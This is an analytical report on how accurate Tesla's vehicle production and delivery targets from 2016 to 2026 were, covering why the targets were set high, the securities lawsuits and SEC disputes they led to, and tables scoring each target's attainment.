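Tesla set its annual guidance more cautiously than its weekly targets. Its January 2019 letter gave a delivery range for the year and weekly targets of 7,000 Model 3s at Fremont and 3,000 at Shanghai. Tesla had delivered 90,966 cars in the last quarter of 2018, and four more quarters at that rate would have come to about 364,000, which was within the range. To meet the weekly targets, Tesla had to raise Model 3 output at Fremont by almost half and build a factory in Shanghai. It ended the year near the bottom of its delivery range and missed both weekly targets.

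The forecast for 2020 is harder to score. Hudson Labs marks it as wrong, and deliveries did fall short. But Tesla warns that its first count of deliveries can be off by 0.5 per cent or more, which here is about 2,500 cars, several times the shortfall. The pandemic had also closed Fremont for much of the second quarter. The forecast was still less accurate than the small shortfall makes it look, because "comfortably" implies that Tesla was planning for well over 500,000 cars. That January, it listed capacity for 640,000 cars a year and expected to add another 100,000 by the middle of the year.

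### How late the 2016 goals were

Tesla had planned to build 500,000 cars a year by 2020 (Tesla, 2016). In May 2016, after more than 325,000 people reserved a Model 3 in a week, it brought the date forward to 2018. It acknowledged that a fivefold increase in two years would be "challenging". It expected to spend about 50 per cent more on factories and equipment in 2016 than the planned $1.5 billion. On the accompanying call, Musk put the target for 2020 "closer to a million", according to EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk forecasts one million cars by 2020* (2016).

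Tesla built about half of the 500,000 cars it had planned for 2018. It first passed that number in 2020, which was its original target year but two years later than the revised target. The reservations were good evidence that Tesla could sell more cars, but they did not shorten the time it needed to learn to build them.

Tesla came closer to meeting the second goal. It first built a million cars within twelve months in the year to March 2022, fifteen months after the end of 2020. If "closer to a million" means only more than 750,000, the midpoint between 500,000 and a million, Tesla met the goal in the year to September 2021, nine months late. Musk's two goals allowed two years for production to double from 500,000 to a million. Tesla did it in fifteen months, so all of the delay in reaching a million arose before production reached 500,000.

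### Fifty per cent a year, on average

In January 2021 Tesla told shareholders that it expected deliveries to grow by an average of 50 per cent a year "over a multi-year horizon". It added that growth might be faster in some years, probably including 2021.

This goal was hard to prove wrong because Tesla did not say when the horizon ended. A bad year could always be one of the slower ones, with faster years still to come. The base year was also open to argument. Average compound growth over n years is

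g = (D_n / D_0)^(1/n) − 1,

where D_0 is deliveries in the base year and D_n is deliveries n years later. Only the first and last years matter, so one exceptional year near the start can keep the average high for a long time.

| Year | Deliveries | Growth that year | Average since 2020 | Average since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 936,222 | 87% | 87% | – |
| 2022 | 1,313,851 | 40% | 62% | 40% |
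| 2023 | 1,808,581 | 38% | 54% | 39% |
| 2024 | 1,789,226 | −1% | 38% | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,636,129 | −9% | 27% | 15% |

Tesla was ahead of its 50% growth goal until the end of 2023 if growth is measured from 2020, but it was never on course if growth is measured from 2021. The natural base is 2020, the last full year before Tesla announced the goal. However, the pandemic held down deliveries that year, which raises any average growth rate calculated from it.

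Musk's forecast for 2022 alone had no such protection. Tesla had to close its Shanghai factory for about three weeks that spring, and company-wide production fell from 305,407 cars in the first quarter to 258,580 in the second. If Tesla had matched its first-quarter output in the second, production would have grown by 52 per cent in 2022, so the closure is enough to explain why it grew by only 47 per cent. The closure doesn't fully explain the shortfall in deliveries, which would have grown by only about 45 per cent even if Tesla had built and delivered the missing cars.

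In January 2023 Tesla told shareholders it would "remain ahead" of 50 per cent compound growth by producing around 1.8 million cars that year. That was only 37 per cent more than it had delivered in 2022, but Tesla had grown so fast in 2021 that it could now grow more slowly and still stay above a 50 per cent path from 2020, which required about 1.69 million cars in 2023. Musk said on the earnings call that Tesla could build closer to two million if nothing went wrong, but that the guidance was lower to allow for the problems that usually arose. The Model 3's weekly targets had made no such allowance. Tesla's production in 2023 matched the guidance almost exactly.

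The 50% growth path then became much steeper, requiring 2.53 million deliveries in 2024. Tesla's listed capacity at the start of that year was about 2.35 million, so it would have fallen short even if it had run every line at full capacity and sold every car.

Tesla dropped the goal without saying so. Its January 2024 outlook left out the 50 per cent figure, which had been there three months earlier. Tesla described itself as "between two major growth waves", the first from the Model 3 and Model Y and the second from cars it had yet to launch. In April it used the figure again, writing that its existing lines would allow "more than 50% growth over 2023 production". This meant total rather than annual growth, and it had no deadline.

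The new forecast for 2024 was nearly as hard to falsify as the old goal, since a growth rate "notably lower" than 38 per cent could be 20 per cent, zero or negative. In October Tesla made a more definite forecast of slight growth for the year. To meet that forecast, it needed to deliver at least 514,926 cars in the last quarter. It delivered 495,570, a quarterly record, but the annual total was 19,355 cars below that of 2023. On the October call Musk also gave a best guess of 20 to 30 per cent growth in 2025, but deliveries fell by almost 9 per cent that year.

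### Twenty million cars by 2030

In September 2020 Musk said that Tesla would probably be making 20 million vehicles a year before 2030, about twice as many as Toyota, the largest car maker, sells. This is almost the same target as 50 per cent annual growth, which would take Tesla's deliveries from 499,550 in 2020 to 19.2 million in 2029.

Unlike the 50 per cent goal, the 20 million goal had a number and a date, so Tesla can fail to meet it. Nobody could check the result for nine years, and Hudson Labs still listed the goal as "not yet assessable" in 2026, but forecasters can judge Tesla's progress sooner. In 2025 Tesla delivered 43 per cent of what steady growth of 50 per cent a year would have required. To reach 20 million in 2029, it would have to grow by 87 per cent a year for four years in a row. It has managed that rate once since 2020, in 2021, when it started from less than a third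 of its 2025 volume.

The battery plans were on a similar scale. Musk was aiming for three terawatt-hours of cells a year by 2030, and Tesla's listed 4680 capacity in mid-2026 was little more than 1 per cent of that. Tesla also buys cells from other companies, so its own capacity never strictly limited how many cars it could make, but the gap is a fair sign of how far the company had moved from the plan.

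Tesla repeated the aim of 20 million in its annual reports on its environmental and social impact, then left it out of the one published in May 2024, again without an announcement. The number came back in 2025 in a pay plan for Musk, but as a cumulative total that includes cars already delivered.

In October 2026, Musk set a smaller target of 5 million cars a year by about 2030, according to De Lombaerde's *Musk and Tesla Target a Big 2030 Milestone* (2026). Avto magazin's *Pet milijonov izdelanih avtomobilov predstavlja le četrtino obljub Elona Muska* (2026) notes that this is a quarter of the earlier promise but still almost three times Tesla's best annual output.

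The headline of IT之家's *5年内产量翻番* (2026) describes Tesla's new target of 5 million cars in 2030 as a doubling of output in five years. This understates the increase, because it compares the target with Tesla's capacity of about 2.4 million instead of its output. Tesla built about 1.76 million cars in the twelve months to September 2026, so output would have to rise to 2.8 times that. This would take growth of about 28 per cent a year, which Tesla last achieved in 2023.

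### From too few cars to too few buyers

Until 2022 Tesla could usually sell nearly every car it made. Over the following year it began to have trouble finding buyers at the prices it wanted to charge. As a first indication of this change, the table compares output in the last quarter of each period, multiplied by four, with the capacity Tesla listed at the time. Tesla gives several capacities only as minimums, so the percentages are approximate.

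| Period | Cars built | Listed capacity at the end | Final quarter, annualised, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 930,422 | 1.05 million | 117% |
| 2022 | 1,369,611 | 1.9 million | 93% |
| 2023 | 1,845,985 | 2.35 million | 84% |
| 2024 | 1,773,443 | 2.35 million | 78% |
| 2025 | 1,654,667 | 2.35 million | 74% |
| 12 months to September 2026 | 1,758,893 | About 2.4 million | 77% |

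At the end of 2021, Tesla was building more cars than its listed capacity because output at Shanghai had exceeded the "more than 450,000" that Tesla still listed for the factory. Three years later, over a fifth of the company's capacity was unused. Weak demand could explain this, but a factory can also run below capacity because it is new or lacks parts. Prices and stocks of unsold cars help distinguish between these explanations.

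The US price of the long-range Model Y rose from less than $50,000 in early 2021 to $65,990 by the middle of 2022, as one would expect when a company has more orders than cars. In January 2023 Tesla cut it to $52,990, about 20 per cent less. The cut may have been partly a response to a federal tax credit of up to $7,500, which at the time was available on this version only below $55,000. But Tesla had also cut prices in China, where that credit did not apply. Musk said later in January that orders were coming in at almost twice the rate of production, so demand was strong at the new price.

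Tesla's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from 25.6 per cent in 2022 to 18.2 per cent in 2023 as it cut prices. Tesla therefore met its 2023 guidance of 1.8 million cars partly by accepting much less money for each one. A volume forecast does not specify a price, so a company can meet one it would otherwise miss by cutting prices far enough.

Stocks of unsold cars rose too. Tesla had 11 days' worth of sales in stock at the end of 2019, its lowest level in four years, and about 4 at the end of 2021. By March 2024 it had 28 days' worth. Tesla changed how it calculated this figure in between, but that can't account for a sevenfold rise.

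Tesla's deliveries fell by 9 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 from a year earlier, and the company partly blamed problems at its factories. It was introducing a new version of the Model 3 at Fremont, attacks on ships in the Red Sea had delayed parts for Berlin, and arsonists had cut off the Berlin plant's power. These problems reduced production, but Tesla still built 46,561 more cars than it delivered, so a general shortage of cars cannot explain most of the fall. It may have been short of one model while it had too many of another. Over the rest of the year Tesla delivered more cars than it built, which reduced its stock. For 2024 as a whole, production fell by 3.9 per cent and deliveries fell by 1.1 per cent.

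Much the same happened in 2025. Tesla lost several weeks of production in the first quarter while it converted the Model Y lines at all four factories, but still built 25,934 more cars than it delivered (Tesla, 2025). It added a similar number to its stock in the second quarter. In the third quarter, American buyers rushed to use the tax credit before it expired, and Tesla delivered 49,649 more cars than it made (Tesla, 2025).

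The division into a period of too few cars and a period of too few buyers fits the Model 3 and Model Y but not the older Model S and Model X. In January 2019, while Model 3 production was still rising, Tesla expected weaker sales of the two older models because a tax credit had just shrunk and people had bought early to get it. It stopped taking orders for the cheapest versions and cut working hours on the line. Production of the two models fell by 44 per cent in a single quarter. Musk's larger goals assumed that Tesla would always find buyers, but by 2019 there was already some evidence that this was not true of every model.

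### Batteries as the limit again in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, Tesla again built more cars than it delivered, this time by 50,363. Quartz (2026) reported that deliveries were well below analysts' forecasts of around 370,000. Demand recovered in the second quarter, when deliveries rose by 25 per cent from a year earlier, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2026 deliveries jump 25% to 480,126, beating estimates* (2026).

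In July Tesla named battery packs as the main near-term limit on output, and in October batteries were still holding back volumes. EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits* (2026) reported that the order backlog was by then the highest since the autumn of 2022, just before the big price cuts. De Lombaerde quotes Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, saying sales were "constrained primarily by production".

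| Quarter | Built | Delivered | Built minus delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 408,386 | 358,023 | +50,363 |
| Q2 2026 | 451,758 | 480,126 | −28,368 |
| Q3 2026 | 464,391 | 486,532 | −22,141 |
| Total | 1,324,535 | 1,324,681 | −146 |

The quarterly figures fit this account. Tesla delivered more cars than it built in both the second and third quarters, and by the end of September it had sold the equivalent of the whole surplus from the start of the year. It could not do this for long, so further growth in deliveries would soon require more production. Deliveries in the first nine months were about 9 per cent higher than in the same period of 2025, so 2026 will probably end the two-year decline.

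It is unclear how strong demand is. Musk named Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, as its main cause, but he did not say how far orders exceeded output, and Tesla did not say how many more cars it could have built without the battery shortage. Fox Business' *Tesla posts stronger-than-expected quarterly deliveries* (2026) attributed the third-quarter result to European sales that made up for weaker demand in the United States and China. Deliveries that quarter were 2 per cent lower than a year earlier, although the tax-credit rush had made the year-earlier quarter unusually strong.

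Output was still 6 per cent below the 494,989 cars of late 2023, so Tesla had once obtained battery packs for more cars than it was now building. New models, different suppliers or competing uses for the cells might explain the change. If packs were the slowest step, the capacity of 2.4 million cars a year that Tesla listed in October 2026 was what its assembly lines could build with enough batteries, while its actual output was running at about 1.86 million a year.

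## Why the targets were set so high, and what the courts made of them

Tesla's production targets were too high far more often than they were too low. Musk may have believed them, set them to make employees and suppliers hurry, or set them to raise money and support the share price. More than one of these explanations could be true. Investors and federal agencies challenged some of the targets, but no court decided whether Musk believed them.

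### Sincere optimism

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in the 1970s for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 students finishing their honours theses when they expected to hand them in, and when they would do so if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

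| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went well | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30 per cent of the students finished by the date they had given as their best guess. On average they took 64 per cent longer than that guess, and a week longer than their worst case. Further experiments in the paper suggested that people underestimated because they mostly imagined how the work would go and seldom thought about earlier projects. When they did remember being late, they tended to blame something that seemed unlikely to happen again. People predicting when somebody else would finish were not over-optimistic.

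Tesla's explanations for the Model 3's missed dates follow this pattern. In November 2017 it correctly blamed two zones of the battery module line, then set a new date less than five months away, apparently without allowing for other problems.

Musk has described himself as an optimist about time. At Tesla's annual meeting in June 2018, a shareholder asked whether he should keep discounting dates given in "Elon time". As Wieczner reported, Musk replied, "I think I do have an issue with time", and said he was trying to "recalibrate" his estimates. At the same meeting, he made at least 30 predictions about the timing of Tesla's products. He had said much the same about recalibrating to his biographer Ashlee Vance, whose book came out in 2015. Four weeks after the meeting, Tesla announced the target of 6,000 Model 3s a week by late August, which it missed.

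The planning fallacy explains one person's estimate better than a company's. The students worked alone, while Tesla had experienced production managers who could have corrected Musk's dates. Tesla could also forecast well when it chose to. Its August 2018 letter accurately forecast quarterly output, alongside a weekly target that Tesla missed.

### Deadlines as a management tool

Ambitious goals can improve performance even when people fall short of them. Locke and Latham reviewed 35 years of research in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) and found that people with specific, difficult goals usually achieve more than people told to do their best. In a 1975 field study, Latham and Baldes worked with drivers who were loading logging trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal maximum weight. After the drivers received a goal of 94 per cent, their loads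 rose to around 90 per cent within a few months.

The drivers' goal was difficult but possible, and each driver could reach it mostly through his own effort. A car factory's output, however, depends on thousands of parts from hundreds of companies. A supplier that buys machines for 5,000 cars a week loses money if Tesla builds only 500, so it has a reason to wait if it expects Tesla to be late. If enough suppliers wait, Tesla will be late. A firm public date might persuade them all to prepare at once, at least until Tesla has missed a few such dates.

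Musk explained this use of deadlines to investors on an earnings call in May 2016. He said Tesla had told its staff and suppliers to be ready for volume production of the Model 3 on 1 July 2017. On whether Tesla would actually achieve it by then, he said "of course not", because it could not build a car with 1 per cent of its parts missing. But he said everyone still had to take the date seriously, and there had to be penalties for missing it.

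That call is the best evidence that Musk sometimes set dates he did not expect to meet. But this does not fully explain the high targets. After allowing for late suppliers, he gave a "rough guess" of 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3s in the second half of 2017. Even the lower figure was 37 times what Tesla built. If the guess was sincere, Musk's real expectations were also far too high.

At the 2018 meeting, Musk said that his brother Kimbal used to give him a false, early time for the school bus, and that he would arrive after that time and still catch it. However, he told Vance that he never deliberately set impossible goals, because they were demotivating.

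Tesla also rewarded some employees for reaching production milestones. In 2014, it granted share options to staff other than Musk (Tesla, 2019). A quarter of each award depended on completing the first Model 3 for sale, and another quarter on building 100,000 vehicles within twelve months. Neither milestone had to be reached by a set date, so the awards encouraged employees to build cars quickly but did not penalise them for missing a deadline.

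### Money and the share price

Tesla needed outside money to build the Model 3, and it twice raised some soon after announcing an ambitious target. In May 2016 it brought its goal of 500,000 cars a year forward from 2020 to 2018, and later that month it sold shares for more than $1.4 billion. On 2 August 2017 it forecast that it would be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year, and within two weeks it had sold $1.8 billion of bonds due in 2025, at 5.3 per cent interest.

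Investors who expected a slow ramp would probably have wanted a higher return. Every extra percentage point of interest on the bonds would have cost Tesla $18 million a year, or $144 million over eight years. Tesla had forecast just over 1,500 Model 3s for the third quarter. It missed that figure badly, but bond buyers could not know this until October, after they had paid.

The timing is suspicious, but an honest car maker would also usually raise money at about the time it announces its plans, because it has to pay for machines before it can use them. People can also become more optimistic when they have more to gain from finishing early. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found that taxpayers who expected a refund were more over-optimistic about when they would file their returns than those who did not. A chief executive who needs investors to believe a target date may therefore come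 to believe it himself.

Musk's pay gave him an incentive to increase production and Tesla's market value (the total price of its shares), but it did not directly reward him for announcing a target or meeting a weekly rate. The table compares his two awards with the one for other employees.

| Award | Production milestones | Market value required |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2012 | Prototypes and first production vehicles of the Model X and Model 3; 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 vehicles in total | $4 billion more for each of ten parts, starting from $3.2 billion |
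| Other employees, 2014 | First production vehicles of the Model X and Model 3; 100,000 vehicles in twelve months | None |
| Musk, 2018 | None; revenue or profit over four quarters | $100 billion for the first of twelve parts, then $50 billion more for each |

The 2012 pay plan rewarded Musk for getting the first Model 3 built, which Tesla did on time, but not for how quickly output rose afterwards. Its later targets of 200,000 and 300,000 vehicles counted every car Tesla had ever made, so reaching 5,000 Model 3s a week in June 2018 instead of December 2017 made little difference to those totals.

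The 2018 award was more closely tied to the share price. To earn the first part, Musk had to roughly double Tesla's market value and keep the average at that level over both six months and 30 days, so a production target that lifted the shares for a week would not have been enough. Tesla also had to reach an operational goal, such as $20 billion of annual revenue, which it could do only by selling cars. By the time Tesla filed its 2019 accounts, Musk had not earned any of the 2018 options.

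The awards are therefore weak evidence that Musk inflated weekly targets to increase his pay. He already owned about a fifth of the company, which gave him a larger and more immediate interest in the share price. But he also stood to lose when Tesla missed a target and the price fell.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Tesla's internal forecasts from 2017 would be the most useful evidence. If its production schedule and its cash forecast both assumed 5,000 cars a week in December, Tesla believed it could meet the target. If the schedule given to staff assumed 5,000 but the finance department was planning for 2,000, the higher figure was a management tool. If both plans assumed fewer than 5,000 and Tesla gave that figure only to investors, it was probably trying to impress them.

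Without those documents, Tesla's spending gives some indication of what it believed. It invested $3.4 billion in 2017, which suggests that it was seriously preparing for high output. But it cut investment in 2018, which did not fit its renewed promise of 10,000 a week.

Musk bought about $35 million of Tesla shares in May and June 2018, shortly before the deadline for 5,000 a week. This is some evidence that he expected to meet the target, since otherwise he would have had reason to wait. But the purchases were tiny compared with his existing stake, and he may have made them to reassure other investors.

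Sincere optimism best explains the targets of 2016 and 2017. Tesla spent heavily on the Model 3, and even its two-month forecasts were badly wrong, although exaggeration was easiest to expose over so short a period. From mid-2018 optimism explains less, because Tesla published cautious volume forecasts alongside higher weekly targets. Part of that difference is legitimate, since a factory's best week should beat its average. The rest suggests that Tesla used the weekly targets to push its staff, impress investors or both.

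### Wochos v. Tesla

Shareholders sued Tesla in October 2017, shortly after it reported building only 260 Model 3s in the third quarter. They alleged that Tesla and its executives had misled investors about how ready the company was to produce the car. According to their complaint, managers told Musk in 2016 that there was "zero chance" of making 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. If this is true, Musk heard the warning before Tesla published its weekly target. The case ended before a trial, so the investors never had to prove the allegation.

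Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit. In ruling on such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would be enough to win, without weighing evidence. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors usually cannot demand a company's internal documents until their suit has survived this motion. The shareholders therefore had no access to Tesla's internal forecasts through the lawsuit.

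The same law contains a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. Congress wanted companies to be able to publish forecasts without facing a lawsuit whenever one turned out to be wrong. A court can apply it in these steps:

1. It decides whether the statement is forward-looking. Projections qualify, as do management's plans and objectives for future operations and the assumptions behind them. Statements about present or past facts do not.
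2. If the statement is forward-looking, the court checks whether the company identified it as such and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. If it did, the claim fails, even if the speaker did not believe the forecast.
3. If the warnings were missing or inadequate, the investors must show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

A forecast too trivial to matter to investors is also protected. The company needs only one of these protections, so once it has given adequate warnings, the court does not have to examine what the speaker knew.

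The district court dismissed the shareholders' suit for good in March 2019, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in January 2021. Tesla's target of 5,000 cars a week was an objective for future operations, so it counted as a forward-looking statement, which federal securities law protects if it comes with adequate warnings. Tesla's filings had warned investors that it had been late with earlier vehicles and might have trouble with the Model 3's suppliers and production.

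The investors' best argument was that "on track" described Tesla's present situation, and was false if Tesla already knew that it could not meet the date. The Ninth Circuit agreed that a company can be liable for a false statement of current fact even if it appears next to a forecast. For example, "we will make 5,000 cars a week by December" is a forecast, while "we have installed every machine we need to make 5,000 a week" is a claim about the present that investors can check. But the court held that "on track" did not add a specific enough fact to the target. Anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable, and if that implication counted as a statement of current fact, investors could get around the safe harbor in almost every case.

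The "zero chance" allegation therefore did not save the suit. It was evidence about what Musk knew, and the court could rule for Tesla without deciding what he knew. Even if the allegation was true, he might have disagreed with the warning. The rule's drawback is that it can protect an executive who privately expects to miss a target, provided the company has published suitable warnings.

People who had bought Tesla's bonds in August 2017 filed a similar suit in October 2018. They alleged that the company had misrepresented how many Model 3s it expected to build by the end of 2017. The parties agreed to pause the case and dismiss it if Tesla won the shareholders' appeal, which it did. The bond sale is the closest link between a production target and money Tesla raised, but no court ruled on whether Tesla had misled the buyers.

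### The "500k" tweet

In September 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued Musk over tweets about taking Tesla private. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations. Musk also had to follow company rules that required approval before he published anything that could be material to shareholders, meaning important enough to affect their decisions. The rules listed projections and forecasts as examples.

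On 19 February 2019, Musk wrote on Twitter that Tesla had built no cars in 2011 but would make "around 500k" in 2019. This was at least 100,000 more than Tesla's guidance of 360,000 to 400,000 deliveries (Fortune, 2019). According to the SEC's *Motion and Memorandum of Law* (2019), one of Tesla's lawyers saw the tweet only after Musk had published it, then met him to draft a correction. About four and a half hours after the first tweet, Musk wrote that he had meant an "annualized production rate at end of 2019 probably around 500k", or 10,000 cars a week, and that he still expected about 400,000 deliveries that year.

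Even the corrected version was more optimistic than Tesla's January letter. In the letter, Tesla had allowed itself until mid-2020 to reach that rate and made the target conditional on Shanghai. Musk gave the end of 2019 without the condition, and used the top of the range for deliveries. Tesla fell short of both figures.

The correction also confused Fortune (2019), which took it to mean that Tesla was already producing 10,000 cars a week in early 2019, when it was building fewer than 5,000 Model 3s a week.

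On 25 February the SEC asked the court to order Musk to explain why he should not be held in contempt, arguing that he had published inaccurate, material information without approval. Musk replied that he thought he was repeating figures Tesla had approved for its January results, and his lawyers called the tweet "celebratory and forward-looking". The SEC answered that the January letter contained no forecast of 500,000 cars in 2019. In any case, Tesla's policy required Musk to get fresh approval to reuse an approved statement after more than two days, and 20 had passed. In March the SEC told the judge that Musk had not sought approval for any of his tweets about Tesla (Hull, 2019, *Elon Musk Hasn't Had a Single Tesla Tweet Pre-Approved by a Lawyer*).

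The SEC argued that violating a court order can be contempt even if the violation is not wilful. It did not have to prove that Musk had lied, so the dispute was mainly about whether he had needed approval for the tweet. According to Teslarati, the judge told both sides to put their "reasonableness pants on" and reach an agreement. *Tesla CEO and the SEC Settle Legal Battle* (Hull, 2019) reports that they did so on 26 April, before the court had ruled on contempt. Musk apparently paid no fine for the tweet.

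The amended settlement replaced the general test of what was material with a list of topics. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk, SEC settle legal fight over his tweets about Tesla* (2019) reported that these included Tesla's finances, proposed mergers, and production and delivery numbers. The Drive quoted the requirement that an "experienced securities lawyer employed by the company" approve such statements in advance. Musk needed approval for any production figure, actual or forecast, that was new or differed from Tesla's official guidance.

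This arrangement could stop Musk from contradicting official guidance, but it could not make the guidance more realistic. He could still repeat an ambitious target without approval if Tesla had already published it in an approved statement. He later tried to end the approval requirement, arguing that it restricted his freedom of speech. An appeals court rejected his argument in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024.

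### How the federal inquiries ended

The SEC separately investigated Tesla's projections for Model 3 production in 2017 and its other public statements about the production ramp-up. It issued subpoenas, and on 4 December 2019 it closed the investigation. That same day, it sent Tesla another subpoena, this time for a new inquiry about certain financial data and contracts, including Tesla's regular financing arrangements.

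The SEC's decision to take no action over the projections is some evidence against deliberate fraud, in a way that the shareholders' defeat is not. The 1995 safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so it would not have prevented the SEC from bringing a case, and the agency, unlike the shareholders, could demand internal documents before suing. But regulators can close an investigation because the evidence is too weak or the case is not worth pursuing, so the decision did not mean that the SEC had found the projections reasonable.

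The outcome of the Justice Department's inquiry is less clear. In October 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI had intensified an investigation into whether Tesla misstated Model 3 production figures (cited in Fortune, 2018). Tesla disputed parts of the report. It said that earlier that year the department had made a voluntary request for documents about its public Model 3 guidance, but had not sent a subpoena. Tesla mentioned the request in its accounts for 2019 but reported no material developments. The department did not publicly charge Tesla or Musk over the projections, and it does not appear to have announced how or when the inquiry ended.

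### What a lawful target tells a forecaster

A company can lawfully publish a target above its own best estimate. Securities law gives companies a strong reason to include warnings, but much less reason to choose a figure they are as likely to exceed as to miss. A forecaster therefore should not treat Tesla's legal victories as evidence that its dates were realistic, or its missed dates as evidence of fraud.

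Tesla had less legal protection when it reported building 5,031 Model 3s in a week than when it promised 6,000 a week by late August, because the first figure described something that had already happened. Specific statements about finished cars, installed machines or signed contracts deserve more weight than objectives, including claims to be "on track", however confident the wording.

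## How accurate the targets were, and whether outsiders did better

Tesla met five of 15 distinct volume targets that it or Musk announced between 2017 and 2024. In the median case, output at the deadline was 94 per cent of the target, but for new vehicles it was less than half. Outside forecasters were not clearly better. Most were too optimistic about the Model 3, as Tesla was, and then too cautious about 2020 and 2021.

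### Three measures and one example

The attainment ratio is actual output at the deadline divided by the target. The slip is the time between the promised date and the date Tesla reached the target. The slip ratio is the time Tesla took divided by the time it had promised, both counted from the announcement, so a ratio of 2 means Tesla took twice as long as promised.

On 2 August 2017 Tesla set a target of making 5,000 Model 3s a week within 151 days. The accuracy scores depend on whether a single week at that rate counts as meeting the target.

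| | Best single week | Quarterly average |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the deadline | 793 (seven working days) | 187 |
| Attainment ratio | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Date reached | End of June 2018 | Second quarter of 2019 |
| Slip | 6 months | 18 months |
| Slip ratio | 332 ÷ 151 = 2.2 | 697 ÷ 151 = 4.6 |

The slip ratio also depends on which announcement it is measured from. Tesla had already mentioned 5,000 a week in May 2017, and measuring from then lowers the single-week ratio to about 1.8. The ratio is 1.6 from the revised promise of November 2017, and 1.0 from January 2018, when Tesla moved the date to the end of June. A company that keeps announcing new dates will probably meet one eventually, so the first deadline is the most informative one to score.

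### Fifteen targets

Each target appears once below, with its original deadline. Where Tesla gave a range or a minimum, the ratio uses the lowest figure that would have met the target.

| Stated | Target | Kind | Attainment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under three months ahead** | | | |
| August 2017 | Over 1,500 Model 3s in the quarter | New vehicle | 0.17 |
| July 2018 | 6,000 Model 3s a week by late August | New vehicle | 0.88 (late September) |
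| August 2018 | 50,000 to 55,000 Model 3s in the quarter | New vehicle | 1.06 |
| **Three to 12 months ahead** | | | |
| August 2017 | 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 | New vehicle | 0.16 |
| January 2019 | 7,000 Model 3s a week at Fremont by the end of 2019 | New vehicle | 0.94 |
| January 2019 | 360,000 to 400,000 deliveries in 2019 | Whole company | 1.02 |
| October 2019 | Over 1,000 Model Ys a week by mid-2020 | Known design | Over 1 (inferred) |
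| January 2020 | Over 500,000 deliveries in 2020 | Whole company | 0.999 |
| January 2021 | Deliveries up more than 50% in 2021 | Whole company | 1.25 |
| January 2022 | Deliveries up more than 50% in 2022 | Whole company | 0.94 |
| Date unclear | 5,000 Model Ys a week at Berlin by the end of 2022 | Known design | 0.60 |
| January 2023 | Around 1.8 million cars built in 2023 | Whole company | 1.03 |
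| **Over a year ahead** | | | |
| August 2017 | 10,000 Model 3s a week in 2018 | New vehicle | 0.47 |
| October 2023 | 250,000 Cybertrucks a year by the end of 2025 | New vehicle | At most 0.18 |
| October 2024 | Deliveries up 20% to 30% in 2025 | Whole company | 0.76 |

Berlin's horizon starts with its first deliveries in March 2022. The October 2024 forecast of slight growth for that year is left out because three quarters of the year had passed. Its score for the fourth quarter alone would be 0.96.

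| Group | Targets | Met | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Three to 12 months | 9 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.25 or more |
| Over a year | 3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| New vehicle | 7 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| Known design | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | – | Over 1 |
| Whole company | 6 | 3 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| All | 15 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 1.25 or more |

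The kind of target seems to matter more than the horizon. One of the three worst results came from a forecast made two months ahead, while most of the accurate forecasts were made a year ahead but covered the whole company. At least one much longer forecast was also accurate. In January 2015 Musk expected Tesla to reach 500,000 cars a year by 2020, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s 2015 Tesla Forecasts Compared To Today* (2018), and Tesla built 509,737 in 2020. But the groups are small and overlap, so 15 targets are too few to separate the two effects properly.

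The attainment ratio favours companies that already make a lot of cars. Musk's guess for 2025 scores 0.76, against 0.47 for the target of 10,000 Model 3s a week, even though deliveries fell in 2025 and Model 3 output grew enormously in 2018. Comparing the promised increase with the actual one corrects for this. Tesla achieved about 80 per cent of the increase it promised for Fremont in 2019 and for its deliveries in 2022. For 2025 the figure is negative, because deliveries fell. A forecast of no change for that year would have been 9 per cent too high, while the low end of Musk's guess was 31 per cent too high.

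Delays are harder to average, because an average can include only the targets that Tesla eventually met, which leaves out the worst failures. Tesla first built 1,500 Model 3s in a quarter three months late, and Berlin reached 5,000 cars a week about three months late. *Tesla is poised to open new factories in 2021* (Hull, 2021) reports that Tesla delivered 180,570 cars in the last quarter of 2020, or nearly 2,000 a day. At that pace, it needed less than six more hours to reach its target of 500,000 for the year. The Cybertruck will almost certainly never reach its target of 250,000 a year, since *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk’s moonshots* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Tesla will wind down production around the middle of 2027.

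Start dates have no attainment ratio, but they do have slip ratios:

| Start of production or deliveries | Slip ratio |
|---|---|
| Shanghai, from the August 2018 schedule | 0.5 |
| Model Y, volume production | 0.7 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 |
| Berlin-Brandenburg | 1.1 |
| Texas | 1.2 |
| Cybertruck | 1.9 |
| Semi, volume production | 4.2 |

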